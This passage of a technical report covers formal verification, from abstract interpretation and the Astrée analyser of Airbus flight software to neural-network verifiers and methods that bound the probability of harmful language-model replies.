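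COOL-MC looks up what the policy does in every reachable state, so it does not need to analyse the network inside the policy. This works only if there are few enough states to visit and the policy depends on the current state alone. A chatbot or coding agent also reacts to the conversation so far, so its state would have to include the whole text, and there are far too many possible texts to visit. If its replies are partly random, one query per state is not enough either.

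The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives formulas for agents that use tools. One, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), forbids access to data before the agent has logged in. Another, G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output), requires a check immediately after every tool call. Both are easy to state because they concern labelled events. However, the second formula holds even if the check is worthless, and neither covers harm the agent does with data it was allowed to read.

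The environment is just as hard to model. A proof about the docking robot holds if the probabilities are right and nothing outside the model can happen. If the model doesn't include a person standing at the dock, the proof cannot show that the robot will avoid one. Engineers can write a fairly complete model of a lock or a small game, but nobody has one for the open internet or for the people an agent talks to.

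Some developers therefore check only what a system does as it runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that inspects the messages between negotiating agents as they are sent, instead of exploring every possible state. The software is fast enough for live use and needs no model of the agents. It can catch a message that breaks a rule, but it cannot guarantee in advance that the agents will never try to send one.

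## Abstract interpretation: proving properties by safe approximation

Abstract interpretation proves properties of a program by running it on simple descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 100", instead of on the values themselves. Each description covers every value that a variable could have at a given point in the program, and usually some that it could not. If this larger set satisfies the property, so does the program. If not, the tool raises a warning, which may be a false alarm. Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory in 1977.

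Abstract interpretation is sound and always terminates, but it is incomplete. Unlike a search through every state, it stops even on programs whose counters can grow without limit. École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation* notes that sound tools that always stop are much harder to design than tools that may run forever and miss errors.

### Running a program on intervals

For example, a program might have one integer variable, x, that starts at 0, and a loop that adds 2 to x while x is below 100. Each time the loop tests its condition, x is one of 0, 2, 4, …, 100, and the loop ends with x at 100. We want to prove that x is at most 100 at the exit. Running the loop would prove this, but a useful method should also work when the limit is a billion or when there is no limit.

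An abstract domain is the collection of descriptions that an analysis may use. Here it consists of the intervals [a, b], including those with infinite bounds, and an empty interval for points that the program cannot reach. Two maps connect the intervals with ordinary sets of numbers:

- The abstraction map, α, takes a set to the smallest interval that contains it, so α({0, 2, 4}) = [0, 4].
- The concretisation map, γ, takes an interval to the set of all whole numbers in it, so γ([0, 4]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

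Converting the set to an interval and back has added 1 and 3. This conversion can add values but never lose any. In general, the maps α and γ must be defined so that α(S) lies within an interval I exactly when S is a subset of γ(I).

Each instruction also needs a transfer function, which describes its effect on intervals. Adding 2 to x turns [a, b] into [a + 2, b + 2]. The test x < 100 cuts off everything above 99, so it turns [0, 200] into [0, 99]. Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis takes the smallest interval that contains both results. If f is what the instruction does to sets and f# is its transfer function, soundness requires that

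f(γ(I)) ⊆ γ(f#(I))

for every interval I. In words, the new interval must contain everything that the instruction could produce from values in the old one. If every transfer function meets this condition, the analysis never misses a value that the program can reach.

### Widening and narrowing

Just before the test, x either still has its initial value or has come round from the previous pass. If I is the interval at this point, known as the loop head, another pass gives

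F(I) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((I ⊓ (−∞, 99]) + 2),

where ⊓ is the overlap of two intervals and ⊔ is the smallest interval that contains both. A fixed point is an interval with F(I) = I. For a proof, it is enough that F(I) lies within I, because I then contains 0 and no pass leads out of it. This makes it an inductive invariant, like those that IC3 looks for.

Applying F repeatedly to [0, 0] gives [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on, and settles at [0, 101] after 51 rounds. With a limit of a billion this would take half a billion rounds, and with no limit it would never finish.

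Widening avoids the wait by comparing the new interval with the previous one and moving any bound that is still moving outward to infinity. Each bound can jump only once, so the analysis soon stops. Narrowing then applies F again and replaces infinite bounds with finite ones where F supplies them.

| Stage | Loop head | After the test x < 100 | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [2, 2] |
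| Widening | [0, ∞) | [0, 99] | [2, 101] |
| Narrowing | [0, 101] | [0, 99] | [2, 101] |

Combining the start value 0 with [2, 101] gives [0, 101], which lies within [0, ∞), so the widened interval was safe. Another pass gives the same interval, so narrowing has reached a fixed point. The loop ends when x is at least 100, so x lies in [100, 101] at the exit. The same few passes would be enough if the limit were a billion.

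### A false alarm and its cure

The interval at the exit includes 101, so the analysis cannot confirm that x is at most 100 and raises a false alarm. The 101 arises because the interval at the test, [0, 99], includes 99, and 99 + 2 is 101. In the real program x is never 99, because it is always even, but an interval cannot represent evenness.

Adding a second abstract domain, parity, can remove the alarm. The parity domain describes a number as even, odd or either. Here x starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even. An analysis with both domains can use each description to tighten the other. After the loop test, "between 0 and 99" and "even" together give [0, 98], and adding 2 gives [2, 100]. Together with the starting value 0, this makes the interval at the loop head [0, 100], so x is exactly 100 at the exit.

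Intervals and parity describe one variable at a time, but other domains relate several variables. Michael Karr's domain consists of linear equations between variables, such as 2x − 3y = 1. In the previous section's program, which can make counterexample-guided refinement run forever, x and y rise together and then fall together until x is 0. Every step changes both by the same amount, so an analysis using Karr's domain keeps the equation x − y = 0 throughout and proves that y is 0 at the end.

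### When an abstraction loses nothing

An abstraction is complete for an instruction if working with descriptions gives the same result as working with exact sets and describing the outcome afterwards:

α(f(S)) = f#(α(S)) for every set S.

If every step is complete, a false alarm is impossible for any property that the domain can express. Adding 2 is complete for intervals, but the test x < 100 is not. Applying the test to the exact set {0, 2, …, 100} leaves the even numbers up to 98, whose interval is [0, 98], while applying it to the interval [0, 100] leaves [0, 99]. For the set {0, 2, 4}, both calculations give [0, 4], so the test is "locally complete", meaning complete for that particular set.

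Completeness depends heavily on how a programmer writes the code. Changing the test in the example to x < 99 doesn't affect the program's behavior, because x is always even, but the intervals become [0, 98] after the test, [0, 100] at the loop head and [99, 100] at the exit. The analysis then avoids the false alarm without tracking parity.

Changing the test to "x is not 100" also preserves the program's behaviour but makes the analysis less precise. Widening gives [0, ∞) at the loop head. Removing 100 from the middle of this interval changes neither bound, so narrowing doesn't help, even with parity added. The two domains together can express the invariant "x is even and between 0 and 100", but the analysis misses it. If the loop used x as a position in a list of 100 items, the tool would warn of an error that cannot occur. In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) relay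 a practitioner's warning that widening can miss invariants the domain contains, and that small, seemingly irrelevant edits can change the outcome.

It would help to know in advance which programs a domain handles without loss. Roberto Giacobazzi and others had already proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, unless the domain is trivial (it keeps either every detail or none). Carpenter and Giacobazzi extend this to local completeness, and show that no algorithm can even list all the locally complete programs and no others. An algorithm can, however, list enough locally complete programs to include at least one for every function that such programs compute. The list is of limited use, because it is undecidable which program on it computes the same function as a given program.

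No algorithm can tell, for every program and number, whether the number lies in the smallest interval containing all the values the program generates. Running the program and recording the smallest and largest values so far approximates this interval from the inside. Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from test runs, takes a similar approach, and a later run may violate an invariant it has inferred. Abstract interpretation approximates the interval from the outside, so its result may be too wide but never too narrow.

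### Correct programs that every tool rejects

A better domain can always remove a particular false alarm, but by Rice's theorem no sound analyser that always stops can avoid them all. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) shows that, for any semantic property that some programs lack, a sound verifier that always stops must wrongly reject at least one program for every function that has the property.

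The idea behind the proof is a program that reacts to its own verdict. Let f be a function with the property and g a function without it. A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can get hold of its own text, so someone can write a program t that works like this:

1. It runs the verifier on the text of t.
2. If the verifier passes t, it computes g.
3. If the verifier rejects t, it computes f.

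If the verifier passed t, t would compute g and lack the property, so the verifier would be unsound. A sound verifier therefore rejects t, so t computes f and the rejection is a false alarm. Adding idle instructions to t gives infinitely many such programs.

A rejection alone therefore proves nothing about what a program computes. But the program t contains a complete copy of the tool that examines it, and engineers don't write flight software that way. Engineers can also inspect the line that caused the alarm.

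Baldan and colleagues extend Rice's theorem beyond what a program computes, to properties such as how fast its running time grows. The original theorem doesn't cover running time, because two programs can sort the same list at very different speeds. The extended version requires that one can fix some of a program's inputs, or feed it another program's output, without changing the property. It also requires an interpreter that preserves the property when it runs other programs. Growth of running time meets these requirements on a one-tape Turing machine. A sound verifier for "takes at least cubic time" must therefore reject even some programs that take exponential time.

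Undecidability arises even in very simple programs. Karr's algorithm finds every linear equation that holds at each point of a program, as long as all assignments are linear and branches are chosen arbitrarily. Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl proved that the problem becomes undecidable once the program may test whether two quantities are equal. Baldan and colleagues get the same result for programs whose only instructions are x := 0, x := y, x := y + 1 and tests for equality. These programs can't directly test whether x and y differ, but they can simulate that test with a new counter that starts at x + 1 or y + 1, rises by an arbitrary amount, and must equal the other variable for the program to continue. This allows them to imitate any computer. Practical tools still use Karr's equations on programs with tests, although they will miss some equations.

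### Astrée and Airbus flight-control software

*AstréeA*, a paper on a successor tool, credits the analyser Astrée with showing that a sound tool can raise few enough false alarms to be useful in verification, which some engineers had believed impossible. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée in November 2001. Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large for its variable. The rules of the language already define these errors, so nobody has to write a specification.

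Even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false alarms in a large program. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) estimate that engineers would need several person-years to rule out the errors by hand if the rate were 5% on a few hundred thousand lines. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose tools typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

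The main program that Blanchet and colleagues studied has 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 variables that last for the whole run. Their first analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it. After refinement it raised 11, and 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, was free of run-time errors. It raised no false alarms and took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC.

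To remove false alarms, the team started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. For each alarm, they looked for the fact that the analysis had missed. If the existing domains could express that fact, they improved a transfer function or the widening; otherwise, they built a new domain. A single improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because the same kind of code kept recurring.

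One such improvement was widening with thresholds. Suppose a control program repeatedly sets x to 0.9x + 35, starting from 0. Ignoring rounding, x rises towards 350 and never passes it. Ordinary widening sends the upper bound to infinity, and narrowing cannot bring it back, because 0.9 times infinity plus 35 is still infinity. With thresholds, the bound climbs through a fixed list such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000. It moves past 100 because 0.9 × 100 + 35 = 125, which is above 100, and stops at 1,000 because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 = 935, which is below 1,000. The interval [0, 1,000] is much wider than x's actual range, but it proves that x never overflows. For updates of this form, any list that contains a large enough finite number works.

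Several domains dealt with patterns that are common in control software:

- **Yes-or-no variables.** A program may set B to "x equals 0" and later divide by x only if B is false. Intervals keep no link between B and x, so they cause a false alarm at the division. Astrée uses small decision trees that store separate facts about x for each value of B. These trees grow quickly, and groups of up to 36 yes-or-no variables made the analysis far too slow. A limit of three per group kept it both fast and precise.
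- **Pairs of variables.** An octagon is a set of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. Tracking every pair among thousands of variables would cost too much, so the analyser groups variables that appear together in the code. This gave 2,600 octagons with four variables each on average, of which only 400 improved the results. Keeping only the useful ones in later analyses cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.
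- **Digital filters.** These smooth a signal by mixing new readings with earlier outputs. The outputs stay bounded, but intervals usually cannot prove it, so the team built a domain of ellipsoids for them. In one short example Astrée finds that the output always stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

The analysis also has to allow for rounding. An example program from the Astrée team adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and prints the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728 because the variables that hold the results are not precise enough. An analysis that assumed exact real arithmetic would be unsound for the program as it runs.

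Astrée's success depends as much on the programs it analyzes as on its abstract domains. Engineers draw the control system as a diagram, and a generator turns most of it into C code. Each program is one large loop that reads its inputs, computes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. It has no recursion, allocates no memory while running, and uses pointers only to pass variables to functions. Blanchet and colleagues note that, in theory, for any finite collection of programs there is a domain that gives full precision. For a single correct program, the domain need only contain the invariant that proves it correct, although someone still has to find that invariant. The practical achievement was finding domains that also worked for new programs in the same family.

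In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas found Astrée far more precise than general-purpose tools on the class of programs it was built for. They still insist that engineers must eliminate the few remaining false alarms, for both safety and industrial reasons. Users can eliminate some of them by adjusting settings, such as the thresholds, without building a new domain.

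The team extended Astrée to the flight-control code of the A380, which has about a million lines according to a talk by Cousot (2007). Airbus began using the tool at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew. Extending the analysis beyond the original family of programs was harder. AstréeA analyses programs in which several tasks run side by side and can interrupt one another. According to *INS*, a project listing by the French national research agency (ANR), it took four years before AstréeA could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, and it still raised many alarms.

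Proving that an aircraft's software has no run-time errors does not prove that the aircraft responds correctly to its pilot, since a program that turned the rudder the wrong way could pass without an alarm. The proof also relies on the information engineers enter about the hardware, chiefly the range of some sensor readings and the longest time the system will run.

Astrée is now a commercial product for C and C++, sold by AbsInt. AbsInt's page *Fast and sound static analysis* lists Airbus and the car-parts maker Bosch among its users, and reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée met the institute's criteria for sound analysis. No similar tool is available for arbitrary code, and even the top-ranked tools in the 2026 verification competition left many of the C tasks unsolved.

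### Infer at Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, could tolerate an occasional crash, but its apps and servers ran on tens of millions of lines of code that thousands of programmers changed every day. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gave up some soundness in its analyser, Infer, to get reports that programmers would act on.

Infer computes a summary of each procedure, which approximates what the procedure needs and what it can return, and reuses the summary wherever other code calls the procedure. When a programmer submits a change, Infer can analyse it without reanalysing the whole program, and it returns results within about 15 minutes on average. The summaries also let it find errors that span many procedures. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it found code that used the result of a date function without checking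 whether the function had returned anything. The missing result came from five procedures further down the call chain, and the path to the error had 61 steps. The Infer team reported this and 14 other bugs to OpenSSL, and all 15 were fixed.

Timing mattered as much as precision. At first Infer ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to programmers. Almost nobody acted on them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. The team then posted reports from the same analysis on each change during code review, and programmers fixed over 70% of the reported problems. By 2019 they had fixed more than 100,000. A fix shows that a programmer thought the report was worth acting on, but it doesn't prove that the report was right, since programmers may change harmless code to silence a warning.

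RacerD is the part of Infer that looks for data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same moment and at least one of them changes it. Its developers originally aimed for verification, which meant proving that a program had no races. They dropped this aim when Facebook's Android engineers, who were about to split their app into parts that run simultaneously, needed help within months. The developers instead proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. This makes the idealised version complete rather than sound, the reverse of Astrée. In the year to March 2018, programmers fixed over 2,500 races that RacerD had found, and they observed only three in the Android app that it had missed, all because of mistakes in its own code.

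Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, follows data from untrusted users to sensitive operations, and uses widening to make sure it finishes. It covers more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server. Distefano and colleagues credit it with finding 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers. They also know of about 11 bugs it should have caught but missed. They learn of such bugs only when someone finds them another way, so the real number could be higher.

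## Verifying neural networks

A neural network is a simple program whose behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

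Verifying a neural network usually means showing that its output stays within a bound for every input in some region. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, of which the one with the lowest score is chosen. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

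The usual requirement for image classifiers is robustness. The network should still give a photograph the same label if each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε.

### Hardness for ReLU networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network breaks such a bound anywhere in a region. Deciding whether the bound holds throughout the region is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete.

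It is easy to see why the problem is hard, because a network can encode a logical formula. Take a formula with on-off variables, made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" that must all be true. Build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

1. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Treat the other clauses in the same way.
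2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. For inputs of 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. For each variable x, compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Let the second output be the sum of these terms.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve satisfiability fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode formulas in much this way. The competition uses them to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance.

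### Hardness for transformers

Language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens and use attention to bring information from some positions in the sequence to others. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each position takes information from just one other position, the one with the highest score. They showed that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, when inputs may have any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time program solves an EXPSPACE-complete problem, whereas NP-hard problems might still turn out to be easy if P equals NP.

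The problem is so hard because a small transformer may accept only extremely long inputs. Suppose the input consists of blocks numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111. At the end of each block, the transformer can use attention to retrieve the previous block's number and check that the current number is one higher. With n-bit numbers, a transformer whose size is polynomial in n can therefore accept only inputs that contain all 2^n blocks.

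Attention can also fetch the most recent block with the same number. If the input goes through the numbers repeatedly, each pass is like a row of a table, and the transformer can compare each cell with the one in the previous row. It can therefore check the complete record of a Turing machine running on a tape with 2^n squares. Bergsträßer and colleagues chose a machine that counts through every number with 2^n bits, so the shortest input that the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

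Transformers can also be Turing-complete, meaning that they can imitate every Turing machine, but only under some conditions. A single pass is not enough, because it involves a fixed amount of work for an input of a given length. Jorge Pérez and others proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if its internal numbers have unlimited precision and it may generate output for as long as it needs, reading back what it has written. An unlimited external memory would also be enough, because it could serve as the tape and the transformer would only have to follow the finite rule table of a universal machine. Rice's theorem applies to these idealised systems.

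Actual models have a fixed context, the largest number of tokens they can take in at once, and store each number in a fixed number of bits. These two limits have different effects:

- **Fixed precision** does not remove the hardness on its own. The EXPSPACE result still holds when every number in the transformer has a fixed number of bits. Precision does matter for decidability, though. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Marco Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for transformers with standard attention, no information about position, and finite but unbounded precision.
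- **Fixed context** makes the problem decidable, because there are only finitely many prompts. It also makes it much easier in theory. A bad prompt has to fit in the context, and one run of the model confirms that it is bad, so the problem is in coNP if the context length counts as part of its size. It is still coNP-complete in the worst case, since transformers contain ReLU networks or something similar.

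An agent that saves notes to files and reads them later has more memory than its context. It is like the finite-memory computers discussed earlier, so predicting its behaviour can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Three ways to bound one network

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the distance of x from 0, so y is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier can try to prove this bound in several ways.

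**Intervals.** Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak. One of the two neurons is always 0, so they can't both output 1, but the interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

**Splitting.** If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so this proves that y is never more than 1.

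**Linear bounds.** Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, which is (x + 1)/2. In the same way, ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. So

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the bound without splitting. Intervals fail here, but linear bounds work because they express both neurons in terms of the same x.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

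The same idea works for any ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron's total before ReLU is z, and z lies between l and u. If l and u are both positive or both negative, ReLU is just z or 0, and no approximation is necessary. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies these lines to a whole network. It starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer, and the method repeats the step until only the inputs are left. The largest value of a linear expression over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever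 end of its range makes the total larger. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

These bounds are sound but not always tight enough. Take y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), again with x between −1 and 1. This y is 0 for negative x, rises to ½, and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 0.6. The linear bounds give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − ½).

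The right-hand side can be as large as 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. The best choice, α = ½, lowers this maximum to 0.75. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α using the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks, but no value is good enough here.

Splitting only the first neuron solves the problem. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. If x is 0 or more, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and choosing α = 1 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½.

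This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses it roughly as follows:

1. Compute a bound for the whole region. If it is tight enough, stop with a proof.
2. Look for an input that breaks the requirement. If there is one, report it.
3. Otherwise pick an undecided neuron and split the problem into two, one in which its total is positive and one in which it is negative. Treat each half in the same way.

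The β in the name refers to the part of the method that uses the extra condition from each split when computing new bounds. Once every neuron is decided, the network is linear on the remaining part of the region, and an exact answer is easy to compute. In exact arithmetic, the method is therefore sound and complete, and it always stops.

The method can be slow because k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases, and the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network could produce about 2 × 10^90. The method still works in practice because many neurons are decided from the start when the region is small, and because one good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once.

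The number of undecided neurons depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so anyone can replace x with two neurons that a verifier may have to split. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites networks to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. Abstract interpretation is also sensitive to edits that don't change what a network computes.

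### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural-network verifiers every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Its regular benchmarks contained 3,373 problems, with average time limits from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

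The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
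| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, which inflate the overall share. Without them it is 91%. Progress has still been substantial. The original ACAS Xu experiments took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

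A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, so most neurons stay either on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their problems let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. Attention also multiplies varying quantities together, which linear bounds handle less well. The transformer set also excludes problems that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove.

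Even when developers train networks to be provably robust, requiring robustness to larger changes lowers both accuracy and the share of images with a proof. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. When each pixel may change by up to 2/255, one network labels 83.5% of test images correctly and has a proof of robustness for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57.2% correctly and has proofs for 35.5%. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

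Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any rival. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it because its creators removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT had ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

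Rounding matters here, as it did for Astrée. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but rounding alone may make a network violate a bound slightly. The order of the additions can also change the result.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. If AI can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, checking a verifier's output without trusting its code becomes more important. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable certificate for every proof as well.

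### Certifying parts of language models

Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16 and nearly a million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The leading models are probably larger.

Text also lacks an obvious region to verify, because words can't be varied by small amounts as the pixels in a photograph can. Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text, and verify every point in a small box around them.

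One example is the competition's sentence classifiers, which are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's creators rewrote each sentence in many ways that kept its meaning, used a language model to turn the versions into embeddings, and took the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A proof covers only the small classifier that reads the embeddings, not the language model that produces them. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence.

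Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million parameters, as detectors of repeated words. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that each head would still give the most weight to the same token if the embeddings changed slightly.

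Their method uses the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the analysis shows that three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The ranges alone don't prove that the first weight is the largest, since the first two could both be 0.5. But the lower ends add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

When each number in the embeddings could change by 0.0005, one of the two heads had a proof for all 60 sentences with a repeated name, while the other had a proof for only 1.7% of them. Looking at the unchanged sentences would not have revealed how large this gap was.

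These certificates cover only small changes. Even changes two to four times as large reach only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other text. For deeper layers and the model's final output, the method estimates part of the error from samples and adds a safety margin, so those results are not complete proofs.

A different approach uses an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running every possible input would also prove such a bound, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. An accurate account of how the network finds the maximum lets a proof cover many inputs at once.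 Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern, which an explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume the worst about each error, and together these assumptions weaken the bound.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers to find a circuit, a small part of a network, that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. Its experiments are on vision models. Nobody has yet extended proofs like these to the behaviour of a large language model as a whole.

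### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

Language models usually sample each token from probabilities that the network computes, so one can fix a prompt and ask how likely a bad reply is. This is a much smaller problem than considering every prompt, and it doesn't require analyzing the parameters.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The tool explores a tree of possible replies. At each step, it takes the most likely unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. A separate program, the checker, passes or fails each completed reply.

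Suppose the replies that have passed so far have a total probability of 0.80, and those that have failed have a total of 0.12. The remaining 0.08 is unexplored, so the probability of passing lies between 0.80 and 0.88. These bounds hold with certainty, no matter when the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the model's reply had a probability below 0.9 of passing, and safe otherwise. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, 279 were provably risky for Llama-3.3-70B, one was provably safe, and 20 were undecided. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, 54 were provably risky and 142 provably safe. Each prompt took about two minutes. However, replies were limited to 32 tokens, about two short sentences, and the tree grows rapidly with reply length.

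They also drew the prompts at random from a larger collection, so they could infer with 95% confidence that at least 14% of the collection is risky for Qwen3-4B. The collection consists of deliberately hostile prompts, so this figure does not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

Other methods guarantee different things:

- **A minimum probability of harm.** Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer the search towards replies that are likely to be harmful, then add up the true probabilities of those they find. The total can never exceed the real probability of harm. It can therefore prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but never that it is safe.
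- **A maximum probability for an unwanted reply.** *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims to keep a model on its intended subject by proving an upper limit on the probability of particular replies outside it. A service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one such reply a year needs a limit of about one in a billion. There are far too many unwanted replies to check them all, so the method estimates the worst case from a sample of them.
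- **A maximum average risk.** *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk of a model that has a filter on its output. The bound is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Bounds of this type depend on future prompts being like the ones in the test, and an attacker can simply choose different ones.

Ordinary sampling also gives an upper bound, but a weak one when failures are rare. If 1,000 replies to a prompt are all harmless, the probability of harm is below about 0.5% with 99% confidence, by the standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues use. Lowering this bound to one in a billion would take about 5.3 billion harmless replies, and the result would still apply only to that prompt.

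### No formula for "does no harm"

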